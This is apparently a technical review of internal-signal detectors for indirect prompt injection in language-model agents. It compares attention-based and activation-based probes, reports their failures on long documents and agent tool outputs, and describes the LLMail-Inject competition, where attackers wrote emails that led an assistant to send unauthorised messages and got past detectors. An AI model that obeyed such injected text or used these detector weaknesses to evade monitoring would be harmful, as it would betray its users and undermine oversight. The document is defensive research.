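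One of the alternatives was a meaningless string of letters, which still gave 0.967. Since that string contains no instruction for the model to be distracted from, the score on this dataset seems to measure how strongly the external text attracts certain heads, whatever comes before it. That may still be a good sign of an injected instruction, but the method's name suggests a different explanation.

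Both datasets also consist of short texts. The detector ranked contaminated texts below clean ones within each dataset, but this doesn't establish that a threshold chosen on one kind of text would work on another.

### Why the score depends on length

The focus score compares two totals, and the total for the external text generally grows as the text gets longer. Let n_I and n_D be the numbers of tokens in the instruction and the external text, and let r be the average weight on an instruction token divided by the average weight on an external token. The score is then

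focus = r·n_I / (r·n_I + n_D)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the instruction has 20 tokens and that r = 20 for clean text. For a message of 40 tokens, the score is 400/440, or about 0.91. For a tool output of 4,000 tokens, it is 400/4,400, or about 0.09. The second score is lower only because the tool output has more tokens. Nothing has diverted the head, and an average instruction token still gets 20 times the weight of an average external one.

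Suppose the 40-token message contains an injected instruction, which lowers r to 1. The message's score is then 20/60, or about 0.33. A threshold of 0.50 would separate the two short messages, but it would also flag the clean tool output. A threshold of 0.05 would not flag the tool output, but it would miss the contaminated message.

A head can avoid this problem if it concentrates almost entirely on the instruction, however much text follows. In the example, r would have to rise from 20 to 2,000 to keep the score at 0.91. Hung and colleagues considered this objection and tested Llama-3 with the same instruction and data of different lengths. The score fell as the data got longer, but they called the fall negligible compared with the increase in length. For choosing a threshold, they should have compared the fall with the gap between the scores of clean and contaminated texts, because even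 a slow fall could become that large over a long enough text.

The effect was drastic in a test reported in *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a competing detector. Run with Qwen2-1.5B, the released Attention Tracker code flagged no clean texts in four datasets of short texts, but it flagged 99% and 98% of clean texts in two collections of documents up to 10,000 words long. It missed between 53% and 100% of contaminated texts in the short datasets and none in the long ones, where it flagged nearly every text, contaminated or not.

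The threshold was evidently too low for short texts and too high for long ones. Hung and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 1.00 with the same model on one of the short datasets, Open-Prompt-Injection. Zou and colleagues used more tasks and attacks, including some optimised by computer, but a badly placed threshold could still explain many of the misses despite the perfect AUROC. Zou and colleagues also found that no single threshold worked well across the four short datasets, so length can't be the only thing that affects the score.

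*LongPIBench* found a less extreme version of the problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attention Tracker flagged 23 to 43% of clean papers, résumés, emails and code changes, and missed up to 21% of the contaminated ones. It did far better than DataSentinel on the same documents, but few applications could tolerate so many false alarms. *LongPIBench* suggests two possible reasons why defences weaken on long texts, but hasn't separated them. The added material may dilute the signal, and the position of the injected instruction may matter.

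*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar difficulty when Google's researchers tried an attention tracker on Gemini. The balance between detection and false alarms depended on the threshold, and at a setting with few false alarms, the tracker caught only some of the automatically generated attacks. The researchers suggest adaptive thresholds as a possible improvement.

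A defender could set separate thresholds for short and long texts, using clean examples of each. They could also use the average weight per token (r in the formula) instead of the totals. But this would overcorrect for a head that puts little weight on most of a long text, because each low-weight token lowers the external text's average and makes the instruction look more dominant.

### The test on AgentDojo

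Kawasaki, of the security company HiddenLayer, and Lee, of Oregon State University, ran what they describe as the first test of Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, using its banking and chat tasks. They computed the focus score at the step where the agent reads a tool's output, treating the user's task as the instruction and the tool output as the external text. They tested the same five models as Hung and colleagues and, like them, selected attention heads using synthetic sentences.

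Before testing, they corrected a bug in the released code. Many models expect a special token at the start of the prompt, and for most of the five models the code inserted it twice, shifting every later token by one position. The code also counted one token too many when measuring the length of the instruction and the data. As a result, it summed attention over slightly the wrong tokens.

The bug doesn't account for the original success, because Attention Tracker still had an average AUROC of 0.97 on the deepset collection with the corrected code, although Llama-3 reached only 0.92, compared with 0.99 in the original paper. The bug probably doesn't explain the false alarms that Zou and colleagues found on long documents either. For Qwen2, only the length counts were wrong, and an error of one token makes little difference in a document of thousands of tokens.

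Attention Tracker's average AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.57 across five models. Llama-3 scored 0.53, Phi-3 0.50, Mistral 0.59 and Qwen2 0.39, and only Gemma 2, at 0.83, did clearly better than chance. Kawasaki and Lee plotted Llama-3's focus scores against prompt length. The AgentDojo prompts were much longer than the deepset ones, and the scores of clean and contaminated cases largely overlapped, while in deepset the clean prompts had visibly higher scores.

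They conclude that long, structured tool outputs undermine the assumption behind the detector. Length can contribute because an injected sentence is a tiny part of a long output and may draw away little of the total weight. Tool outputs also vary in length, which changes the score even without an injection. In the earlier example with r = 20, a clean output of 500 tokens scores about 0.44 and one of 4,000 tokens about 0.09. A difference that large can easily hide the effect of an injection.

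But length can't explain the result simply by lowering every score. If all the scores fell together, their order and therefore the AUROC would stay the same. Kawasaki and Lee didn't shorten the outputs or match clean and contaminated cases by length, so their test doesn't isolate the cause. Another possible explanation is that the models ignored many of the injected instructions. If attention mostly reflects whether a model obeys the injection, the detector would score a case as clean when the model stayed on task, even though the case is labeled as contaminated.

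### What 51 cases can establish

Kawasaki and Lee's AgentDojo sample was very small, with 25 banking cases and 26 chat cases, because they had limited GPU memory. For some experiments, they had to split these cases between training and testing.

If the test used all 51 cases, split evenly between clean and contaminated, a detector guessing at random would have an AUROC between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of tests. The results for Llama-3, Phi-3, Mistral and Qwen2 all fall within this range, so they are consistent with either no signal or a weak one. A smaller test set would widen the range. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five were tested on the same cases.

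The sample is still large enough to reject the strongest version of the original claim, that heads chosen on synthetic sentences work equally well on every dataset. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.97, the average on the deepset collection, would almost never score around 0.5 on 51 cases. But the sample is too small to show how badly these heads do on agents' tool outputs in general, or whether Gemma 2 is a real exception.

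Results were better on two other collections of attacks on agents. With attention heads chosen on synthetic sentences, Attention Tracker averaged 0.72 on InjecAgent, a benchmark of agents that use tools, and 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, a set of attacks on a simulated email assistant from a competition.

The first figure is uncertain because the InjecAgent data had 992 contaminated cases but only 16 clean ones. The second may be too high because the detector could be partly measuring email length. LLMail-Inject contains only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee had GPT-4o-mini remove the injected instructions to produce 272 clean counterparts. Each clean email is therefore shorter than its contaminated original, and shorter texts tend to have higher focus scores even if the head isn't sensitive to injections.

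### AttnDA: using every head

Attention Tracker discards most heads and gives the rest equal weight. Kawasaki and Lee's replacement, AttnDA, uses all of them. It is a linear discriminant, which adds up weighted inputs as a linear probe does, but reads the heads' focus scores instead of activations. For each head, the weight is approximately

w = (μ_attacked − μ_clean) / (σ²_attacked + σ²_clean)

The full formula includes a small correction that keeps the denominator away from zero. AttnDA flags a text if the weighted total is above a threshold. A head whose focus falls sharply and consistently under attack gets a large negative weight, so a high focus score from that head lowers the total, while a head whose focus rises gets a positive weight.

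In the invented example, AttnDA gives the first head a weight of −0.50/0.0034, or about −147, and the second −0.35/0.0032, or about −109. A third head might have a mean score that rises from 0.40 to 0.60 under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. Attention Tracker would discard this head because it keeps only heads whose focus falls under attack. AttnDA would give it a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, so it would count a little.

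Kawasaki and Lee compared the two detectors after fitting them on the synthetic sentences, and again after fitting them on other examples from the dataset used in the test. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Test dataset | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
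| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

AttnDA did well on AgentDojo after training on it, with an AUROC of 0.94. Attention Tracker barely improved with the same training data. When Kawasaki and Lee repeatedly resampled the test cases, 95% of AttnDA's averages fell between 0.84 and 1.00, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from fitting hundreds of weights to a few dozen cases. The training and test cases also came from the same banking and chat tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well AttnDA would work for an agent that does other tasks.

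The weights help explain the difference. In the deepset and LLMail-Inject data, attacks lowered the focus of almost every head in Qwen2, as Attention Tracker assumes. In AgentDojo, they raised it in about 42% of the heads, and Attention Tracker can't use those heads however much AgentDojo data it has. The weights learned on AgentDojo were also almost unrelated to those learned on the other datasets, whereas weights from different resamples of AgentDojo were fairly similar to one another.

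Kawasaki and Lee take this as a sign that injections in agents' tool outputs affect different heads. They don't interpret individual heads, because about a quarter of the heads often changed sign when the training cases were resampled. Differences in length could also produce some of the rises. If the contaminated cases in the small training set happened to have shorter tool outputs or longer user tasks, the ratio would tend to rise in many heads at once.

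### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A defender who has no examples from their own agent might train the detector on a different dataset and hope it transfers. Kawasaki and Lee tried all 12 combinations of different training and test datasets. AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75. AttnDA did better in nine combinations, tied in one and did worse in two.

AttnDA's gain over Attention Tracker is modest, and some of it may be chance. For detectors trained on AgentDojo and tested on the other three datasets, Attention Tracker's averages all fell within AttnDA's 95% ranges. More importantly, AttnDA reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo after training on any other dataset, so it doesn't support the claim of transfer either. It makes the attention weights useful for an agent if the defender can supply labelled clean and contaminated examples from that agent, but Attention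 Tracker was meant to work without such data.

A simpler classifier may transfer better even if it fits its own training data less well. AttnDA treats the heads as independent of one another. Kawasaki and Lee also tested versions that account for correlations between heads, using Qwen2 trained on AgentDojo. The version with all correlations had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary AttnDA on AgentDojo (0.92 versus 0.88), but a much lower one on LLMail-Inject (0.51 versus 0.86) and InjecAgent (0.41 versus 0.84). It also scored higher on deepset (0.94 versus 0.81), although Kawasaki and Lee describe ordinary AttnDA as the best at transferring to all three other datasets. With one model and so few training cases, these results are only a hint about which design to prefer.

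Classifiers trained on activations instead of attention transferred worse in the same tests. A logistic regression on the activations of each model's last layer reached 0.87 to 0.99 on the dataset it was trained on, but averaged 0.58 on the others. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that activations carry more information about the particular text, such as its keywords, which a classifier can learn instead of the signs of an attack. They tested only the last layer, so the comparison doesn't rule out better transfer from earlier layers.

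### The cost of reading attention

Hung and colleagues point out that Attention Tracker needs no extra run of the model, because the working model computes attention anyway. Zou and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds per text for Attention Tracker, compared with 0.75 seconds for DataSentinel.

Memory is a bigger problem. The optimised software that normally runs transformers never stores the full table of attention weights, which has an entry for every pair of tokens in every head. Both attention detectors switch to slower software that does. Kawasaki and Lee found that this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. The table grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt four times as long needs 16 times as much memory to store it. Both detectors use only the last token's row, and Kawasaki and Lee note that software written to keep just that row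 could avoid most of the extra memory use.

Some newer models also have fewer attention weights to read. Gupta and Tembey applied the method to a 2026 Qwen model in which only every fourth layer computes full attention. The original selection rule still found 19 suitable heads, so the method doesn't depend on full attention in every layer.

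## TaskTracker and the change in activations after reading external text

TaskTracker reads activations instead of attention weights, so it avoids Attention Tracker's memory problem. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) compared a model's activations before and after it reads external text. They call a model's diversion from its user's task "task drift". They count it as a security failure even when the injected instruction is harmless, because a model should never treat external text as a source of instructions.

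### Subtracting the user's task

The model reads two prompts. One contains only the user's task, such as a request to summarise some messages, and the other contains the task followed by the messages. TaskTracker records the activation h at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything, and subtracts one from the other:

Δ = h(task and external text) − h(task alone)

A probe then classifies Δ as clean or contaminated.

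The last token's activation depends on the whole prompt, so it should show the effect of an injected instruction. But it also depends on the user's task, which could be almost anything. Suppose that before the model reads an email, one entry of the activation is 1.0 for a summary task and 3.0 for a translation task. A clean email adds 0.5 to it, and a contaminated email adds 1.5. The entry ends at 1.5 or 2.5 for the summary, and at 3.5 or 4.5 for the translation. No single threshold works for both tasks, because the clean email in the translation task scores higher than the contaminated one in the summary task. Subtracting the value from before the email leaves 0.5 or 1.5 for either task, and a threshold of 1.0 separates them.

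For a linear probe, the subtraction gives each user's task its own threshold:

w·(h_full − h_task) + b = w·h_full + (b − w·h_task)

The term in brackets depends only on the task. It cancels the task's effect exactly if the external text changes the score by the same amount whatever the user asked for, as in the example, but transformers don't guarantee this. Clean text also changes the activation, so the probe still has to learn how the change caused by an injected instruction differs. Some later detectors, including PIShield, skip the subtraction and use a single activation.

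### The template, the layers and the two probes

Abdelnabi and colleagues put both prompts inside a template that asks the model to begin by listing the requests it will carry out. The model does not normally write the list. The template is meant to make the last activation before the list reflect the requests the model has picked up. When the researchers did let models write the list, the answers were often too generic to be useful, and some contained invented requests.

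The template may not be necessary. Without it, a linear probe on Mistral 7B had an AUROC of at least 0.995 at four of the five layers tested. Without the template, the detector would also require almost no extra computation, because the working model already computes the activations it needs.

The linear probe is a logistic regression on the difference in activations at one layer. The researchers trained one for each of six open-weight models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Phi-3, Mistral, Mixtral and Llama-3 families. The AUROC rose from only 0.62 to 0.83 at layer 0 to at least 0.99 in all six models at layer 23. In the largest model, Llama-3 70B, the AUROC fell from 0.994 at layer 15 to 0.933 at the last layer.

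The metric-learning probe is a small neural network that reads activations from several layers and turns them into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It learns to place a user's task close to the same task with clean text, and far from a task with contaminated text. For each set of three examples, training reduces

loss = max(0, d_clean − d_contaminated + 0.3)

where each d is the squared distance from the vector for the user's task alone. If d_clean is 0.2 and d_contaminated is 0.4, the loss is 0.1, so training pushes the contaminated example further away. Once its distance reaches 0.5, the loss is zero. The detector flags a text if its distance is above a threshold. In one test with Llama-3 8B, the average distance was 0.20 for clean texts and 1.30 for contaminated ones.

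The best metric-learning probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, slightly below the best linear probes, and were more sensitive to the choice of layers. But they let a defender follow the distance they compute word by word. This distance rose after the start of an injected instruction and kept growing as the model read more of it. This might help a defender find and remove the instruction so that the assistant could still process the rest of the email, but the researchers left that to future work.

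### What "without training on attacks" meant

The training set had 418,110 clean examples and the same number of contaminated ones. Each example paired a user's task with a paragraph from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The task was either a question about the paragraph or a general request such as translation. For the contaminated examples, the researchers inserted another request at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. These requests were harmless trivia questions, language tasks and everyday instructions, with lead-in sentences written by GPT-4.

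The test set had 31,134 examples of each kind. Its injected requests were programming tasks, harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. The researchers had left all three categories out of training. The lead-in sentences resembled known injection attacks more closely than those in training did. Some of the users' tasks contained two requests, while those in training had only one.

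The claim that TaskTracker generalises without training on attacks therefore refers to the content and wording of the injected instructions. The probes were trained on more than 400,000 labelled examples of an instruction inserted into a text. Using harmless instructions for training makes sense, because a harmless request can divert a model as well as a harmful one. But nearly all the test attacks had the same basic form as the training examples, with a separate request placed in a passage of encyclopedic prose.

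With Phi-3 14B, TaskTracker had an AUROC of 0.996 on this test set, compared with 0.988 for Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial text classifier, and 0.974 for Meta's Prompt Guard. TaskTracker's AUROC fell to 0.934 on a private collection of about 13,000 examples that included long documents, several languages, code, tool use and synthetic emails. Prompt Shields, whose training data resembled this collection, scored 0.959, and Prompt Guard scored 0.728. As with AttnDA, training on similar labelled examples helped considerably, and TaskTracker reached 0.989 after retraining.

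### Checking for shortcuts

In the main test set, the clean passages came from HotpotQA, another question-answering collection, while most of the contaminated ones came from SQuAD, so a probe could have scored well by telling the two collections apart. Length alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the contaminated texts were longer than the clean ones in training but shorter than the clean HotpotQA passages in the test. A smaller experiment with Phi-3 3.8B also used SQuAD passages for both groups, and the AUROC was still 0.999 at several layers.

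In a harder experiment, both groups of texts contained the same questions. The contaminated texts asked the model to answer a question, while the clean texts included the question and its answer as part of the prose. The AUROC was 0.989 to 0.997 at the three deepest layers tested but only 0.58 at layer 7, which had reached 0.997 in the main test with the same model. A probe can thus do extremely well on the main test without distinguishing a request to the model from a question that is part of the text. Probes on the deeper layers could make this distinction, which is good evidence that the activations there reflect more than unusual wording.

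TaskTracker's metric-learning distance seems to reflect whether the model has taken part of the text as a request to itself, which is closest to exposure. The distances were about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected instruction, so they don't measure obedience. They also depend on more than the presence of instructions. When Mixtral had to summarise 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, which are full of requests, the average distance was 1.15, about twice the 0.55 for clean texts, but it fell to 0.54 when the user firmly told the model not to follow anything in the conversation. The 1.15 average also points to a risk of false alarms, since nobody was attacking the model.

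Abdelnabi and colleagues admit they don't know exactly what the activations capture. Their two handwritten attempts to evade the detector failed, but a detector's developers may not think of the attacks that other people would try.

### LLMail-Inject: people against an email assistant

Microsoft researchers and others, including developers of TaskTracker, organised a public competition called LLMail-Inject to test TaskTracker and several other defences. Each participant wrote an email to a simulated assistant's mailbox. A simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or an answer to a question. The attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence didn't flag it, and the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. At the last of four levels, the message had to include a financial figure from another email.

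The competition had two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 839 participants and 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct. Participants knew how the defences worked. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, but after each submission they learned whether the defence had flagged the email and whether the assistant had called the tool correctly. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the best teams won money.

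The organisers compared three detectors: TaskTracker, Prompt Shields and an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to flag injections. They also tested spotlighting, which marks the external text and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in it, and a combination of all the defences. The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is a closed model, so in those tests TaskTracker used a separate open-weight model for detection.

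The success rates below are for the last level with GPT-4o-mini. The average number of attempts covers all four levels of the first phase and counts only teams that succeeded. For the last two columns, the organisers later reran the detectors on emails that had made the assistant call its tool.

| Detector | Teams that beat it | Attempts before first success | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
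|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, two versions | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 43–49% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 14B | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 97% |

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded, but participants could keep trying, and 44% of the teams that tried to beat TaskTracker at the last level did so. Combining all defences reduced this to 17%. In the second phase, nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. Teams made an average of 159 attempts against TaskTracker, with a standard deviation of 518, so effort varied widely between teams.

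TaskTracker's performance also depended on the model whose activations it read. The version with Phi-3 14B caught 76% of first-phase attacks, while the versions with the newer Phi-4 and Phi-3.5-MoE caught 88% and 95%, though all three used the same training data. Both newer versions caught more than 99% of second-phase attacks.

These rates are encouraging, but they don't measure how well TaskTracker holds up against attackers who focus on it. The test included emails aimed at other defences, and most were from the first phase, before the organisers introduced the newer versions. The second phase changed the defences, the levels and the permitted submissions all at once, so the improvement between phases has no single clear cause.

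Avoiding detection may also weaken an attack. In the first phase, about 19% of the flagged emails made the assistant call its tool, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. But participants sometimes submitted harmless emails to see how the defences reacted, which would also lower the rate among unflagged emails.

### What the competition adds to a fixed test set

A fixed test set measures how many existing attacks a detector catches. The competition also measured whether a motivated person could find an attack the detector misses, and how many attempts that took. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attackers usually get less feedback than the participants did, but they can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed.

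The competition also produced attacks that look unlike those in TaskTracker's original test set. Many of the successful emails read like ordinary work messages, so they lack the obvious break between encyclopedic prose and an inserted request. Results on older benchmarks may similarly overstate how well models resist injection. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist it, followed the injected instructions in fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks but in 32% of a set from the competition.

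The competition covered only one kind of harm, sending an unauthorised email. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the attacks also worked in simulated coding, file-upload and calendar tasks, sometimes after rewording, but they didn't report how well TaskTracker detected them in those tasks.

### Unfamiliar documents cause more trouble than unfamiliar instructions

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed a competing detector, also tested TaskTracker in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*. They varied the documents and the injected instructions separately. With Wikipedia articles and everyday instructions, TaskTracker classified 96% of texts correctly. Switching to attack instructions from BIPIA lowered this to 95%, switching to news articles lowered it to 90%, and switching both lowered it to 89%.

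The original paper varied the injected instructions widely, but its public test set used only question-answering passages. Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that the choice of documents deserved at least as much attention. TaskTracker did even worse on long documents in tests by Zou and colleagues. On four datasets of short texts, it flagged at most 5% of clean texts. On two collections of long documents, it flagged 86% and 71% of the clean ones but only 78% and 66% of the contaminated ones, so an alarm on these documents was not evidence of an injection.

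Like DataSentinel, TaskTracker learned only from short texts, which may explain these false alarms. Segmentation may also have contributed. For detectors with limited context, Zou and colleagues split long documents into segments and flagged the whole document if any segment raised an alarm. If they did this for TaskTracker, it would have increased the false positive rate. A badly placed threshold would explain why TaskTracker raised these false alarms despite its good ranking on the private Microsoft collection, which included documents of more than 10,000 tokens.

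Zou and colleagues found that TaskTracker missed 3% of attacks from its own collection, but between 9% and 69% of those in the four short datasets and 62% of those in CyberSecEval2, a security benchmark. Because the miss rate on its own collection was low, a broken installation is unlikely to explain the higher rates elsewhere. No single threshold gave low error rates on all four short datasets.

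The attacks in the long documents asked for a wrong answer to the user's own question. Zou and colleagues argue that task-drift detectors may miss such attacks because the injected instruction is so close to the user's task. DataSentinel was similarly weak against attackers who only wanted the user's own task done wrongly. In the original TaskTracker paper, however, the linear probe detected an extra question about the same passage with an AUROC of 0.999. An extra question still adds a task, which a request for a different answer may not do.

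### When an instruction in the data is harmless

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, object that TaskTracker and similar detectors treat any instruction in external text as an attack. Their example is a writing assistant that calls a grammar tool, which returns advice to simplify long sentences. The advice is an instruction, but following it helps with the user's task. They train a classifier on attention weights to distinguish between instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions.

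Abdelnabi and colleagues' rule is that external text may never give orders. This is simple and doesn't require the detector to judge anyone's intentions, but it is hard to apply when an agent needs advice from its tools or a user asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests. A detector that permits supportive instructions would suit these uses better, though an attacker could try to make an injected instruction look supportive.

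The strict rule seems to cause a moderate number of false alarms on ordinary email. LLMail-Inject tested the detectors on 1,000 real emails from the Enron archive, which contain many everyday requests to send or forward something. TaskTracker flagged 4.0% of them with Phi-3 and 5.7% with Phi-4, so most requests between colleagues didn't set it off. But an assistant that reads 100 such emails a day would raise four to six false alarms, which is too many if each one blocks a message.

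## Five internal signals compared by whether the model obeyed

TaskTracker's distances were about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected instruction. The distraction effect behind Attention Tracker, however, was stronger for attacks that often succeeded. If these patterns hold generally, two detectors with similar scores on an ordinary benchmark may catch quite different attacks. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey tested this by running five internal signals on the same prompts and scoring the attacks a model obeyed separately from those it didn't.

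### What each signal measures

PIShield is a linear probe on the activation of the last token. Zou and colleagues trained it to predict whether a text contains an injected instruction, not whether the model obeyed it. Unlike TaskTracker, it reads the external text without the user's task.

Attention Tracker measures the shift of attention from the trusted instruction to the external text, and uses synthetic attacks only to select its heads.

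Role projections come from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). Chat models mark each part of a conversation with a role, such as system, user or tool output. A role probe predicts a token's role from its activation. An injected instruction may have activations typical of a user's request even though it arrived in a tool output.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an exposure probe to detect whether an agent's latest tool output contains an injected instruction. The probe reads the activation just before the agent starts to write.

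The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, translates an activation into words that the model may be about to use. It estimates how a small change at one layer would alter the final layer's vectors, averaged over many ordinary prompts, then applies the model's output step to get a ranked list of tokens. To turn the lens into a detector, Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier to separate clean from contaminated prompts using the ranks of words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud".

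### 2,000 attacks on each of two models

Gupta and Tembey used two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. For each model, they put 2,000 attacks into a fixed format, with a trusted task followed by a labelled block of external content such as a support ticket, a log or a code file. The controls were 1,000 clean texts in the same format, so that a difference in template couldn't raise a detector's score.

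Each model then answered its prompts, and another model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged each answer twice on whether it followed the injected instruction. Quoting, describing or refusing the instruction didn't count as obeying it. A further pass settled the disagreements and doubtful cases, 645 of the 4,000 initial results. The researchers added these labels only after finalizing every detector's scores, so the labels couldn't influence the training or the choice of layers and heads.

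Qwen obeyed 800 of its attacks and Gemma 569. Gupta and Tembey raised these counts by replacing some failed attacks with rewritten versions that succeeded, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. The table gives the AUROC for each group of attacks against the same 1,000 clean texts.

| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
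| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role projection | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and the Jacobian lens did better on the attacks that the model didn't obey, and the other three signals did better on those it did. The 95% margins are about 0.03 or less, and sampling error is unlikely to explain any of the ten differences. On Gemma, the Jacobian lens was no better than chance at separating obeyed attacks from clean texts.

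Over all the attacks on Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same AUROC, 0.793 and 0.794, which hides the difference between them. Each figure is an average of the two columns, weighted by the shares of attacks that Qwen obeyed (40%) and did not obey (60%). If Qwen had obeyed 90% of the attacks and the column values had stayed the same, PIShield would have scored about 0.66 and Attention Tracker about 0.92. Which detector scores higher can therefore depend on the attacks in the benchmark.

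### Recognising an attack and being influenced by it

Gupta and Tembey explain the split by distinguishing whether the model recognizes an injection from whether the injection influences its answer. A blatant injection produces a strong internal sign of a conflict with the user's task, so a presence probe can easily detect it and the model can easily refuse it. A subtler one may leave a weaker sign and still influence the answer. PIShield's average score on Qwen was 0.856 for attacks that the model didn't obey and 0.594 for those it did.

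A model has to draw on an injected instruction to follow it, so its attention plausibly shifts towards the external text when it obeys. Attention Tracker and PIShield both read the last token, so the position a detector reads doesn't explain the split alone, and what the detector learned to predict also matters.

They also cite *BASIS*, which trained separate probes for presence and obedience. The presence probe separated clean from contaminated prompts perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.707 for predicting which attacks the model would obey. The obedience probe averaged 0.953. These results are more direct evidence for the distinction than the table, because they compare obeyed attacks with unobeyed ones. Gupta and Tembey compare each group only with clean texts, and none of their five detectors was trained on obedience labels.

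The table also can't show that obedience causes the difference, because the obeyed and unobeyed attacks are different texts. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that wording, length, source or type of attack could account for some of the pattern. Length is a particular concern for Attention Tracker because its focus score falls as the external text gets longer. If Qwen tended to obey injections in longer texts, length alone would make Attention Tracker do better on obeyed attacks.

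For the role projection, Gupta and Tembey measured how strongly the external text resembled a system message. Ye and colleagues had found that this resemblance declines steadily with a token's position in the prompt, and inserting genuine system tags made no difference. A longer text has more tokens in late positions, so this score may also depend partly on length.

The rewritten attacks are another possible cause, since they all followed one recipe and were all obeyed. They make up 41% of the obeyed attacks on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on obeyed attacks was about the same on both models, 0.25 and 0.26, so the recipe probably doesn't explain it. The exposure probe's advantage was 0.24 on Gemma but only 0.06 on Qwen, so the recipe is harder to rule out as a cause.

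Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They gave an agent the same harmful command in 212 framings and measured how strongly the command's tokens resembled user text, a score they call "Userness". Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The link held even among framings that claimed the same role. Differences in the command can't explain the result, but the framing could still affect the activations and the agent's behaviour separately.

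### How the adaptations changed the detectors

Gupta and Tembey had to alter most of the methods to run them on the same prompts, and they say their results compare the altered versions, not the original detectors. This matters most for PIShield, whose score of 0.637 on obeyed attacks is far below what its original results suggest.

Zou and colleagues trained PIShield on 20,000 examples, half of them clean, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It flagged an average of 0.5% of clean texts and missed an average of 1.4% of contaminated ones across their test datasets. It flagged at most 2% of clean texts in the two collections of long documents where DataSentinel, Attention Tracker and TaskTracker had flagged most or all clean texts. Its training texts were up to 10,000 words long, which probably helped. The long-document test was also somewhat easy because each contaminated document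 contained the injected instruction three times.

Gupta and Tembey fitted their version of the probe on 680 pairs of clean and contaminated prompts, and gave it the whole prompt instead of the external text alone. The original probe receives only text that should be data, so any instruction there is suspicious. In the new test, every prompt begins with a legitimate task, so the probe has to detect an additional instruction. This is harder and may explain some of the poor result on obeyed attacks. A defender whose software keeps external text separate could use the original design, although Zou and colleagues warn that it may flag legitimate instructions in that text.

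The other adaptations also limit what the scores mean. The exposure probe was trained on agents' tool outputs in AgentDojo but tested on single prompts in a different format. The Jacobian lens classifier used features from the first 20 tokens of the answer, so this version can't block a prompt before the model responds. Ye and colleagues had measured how closely tool outputs resembled user text, whereas Gupta and Tembey measured how closely text inside a user message resembled system text.

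Role projections might also raise many false alarms. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from two collections of real chats and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. In four models, the messages still scored 76 to 88% for resemblance to user text, although most such messages aren't attacks. Ye and colleagues leave open whether a mismatch between the labelled and measured roles could serve as a detector.

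The comparison also covers only two models of similar size and one prompt format, which marks the external text more clearly than many real agents do. A language model judged whether each model obeyed, and the paper does not report checking those labels against human judgments. Both authors work at Operant AI, a security vendor, though none of the five signals is their own. The split is credible because it runs in the same direction in both models, but the individual scores could change considerably in another setting.

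### Exposure in agents that work through many steps

Dong and colleagues designed their probe for agents that take many steps, where an injected instruction may arrive partway through a task. They ran eight open-weight models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo and collected about 61,000 runs per model, except for the largest, Kimi-K3, which had about 15,000. They labelled each agent turn as exposed if the latest tool output before it contained an injected instruction. A turn that follows a clean tool output counts as unexposed, even if an earlier injected instruction is still in the agent's context.

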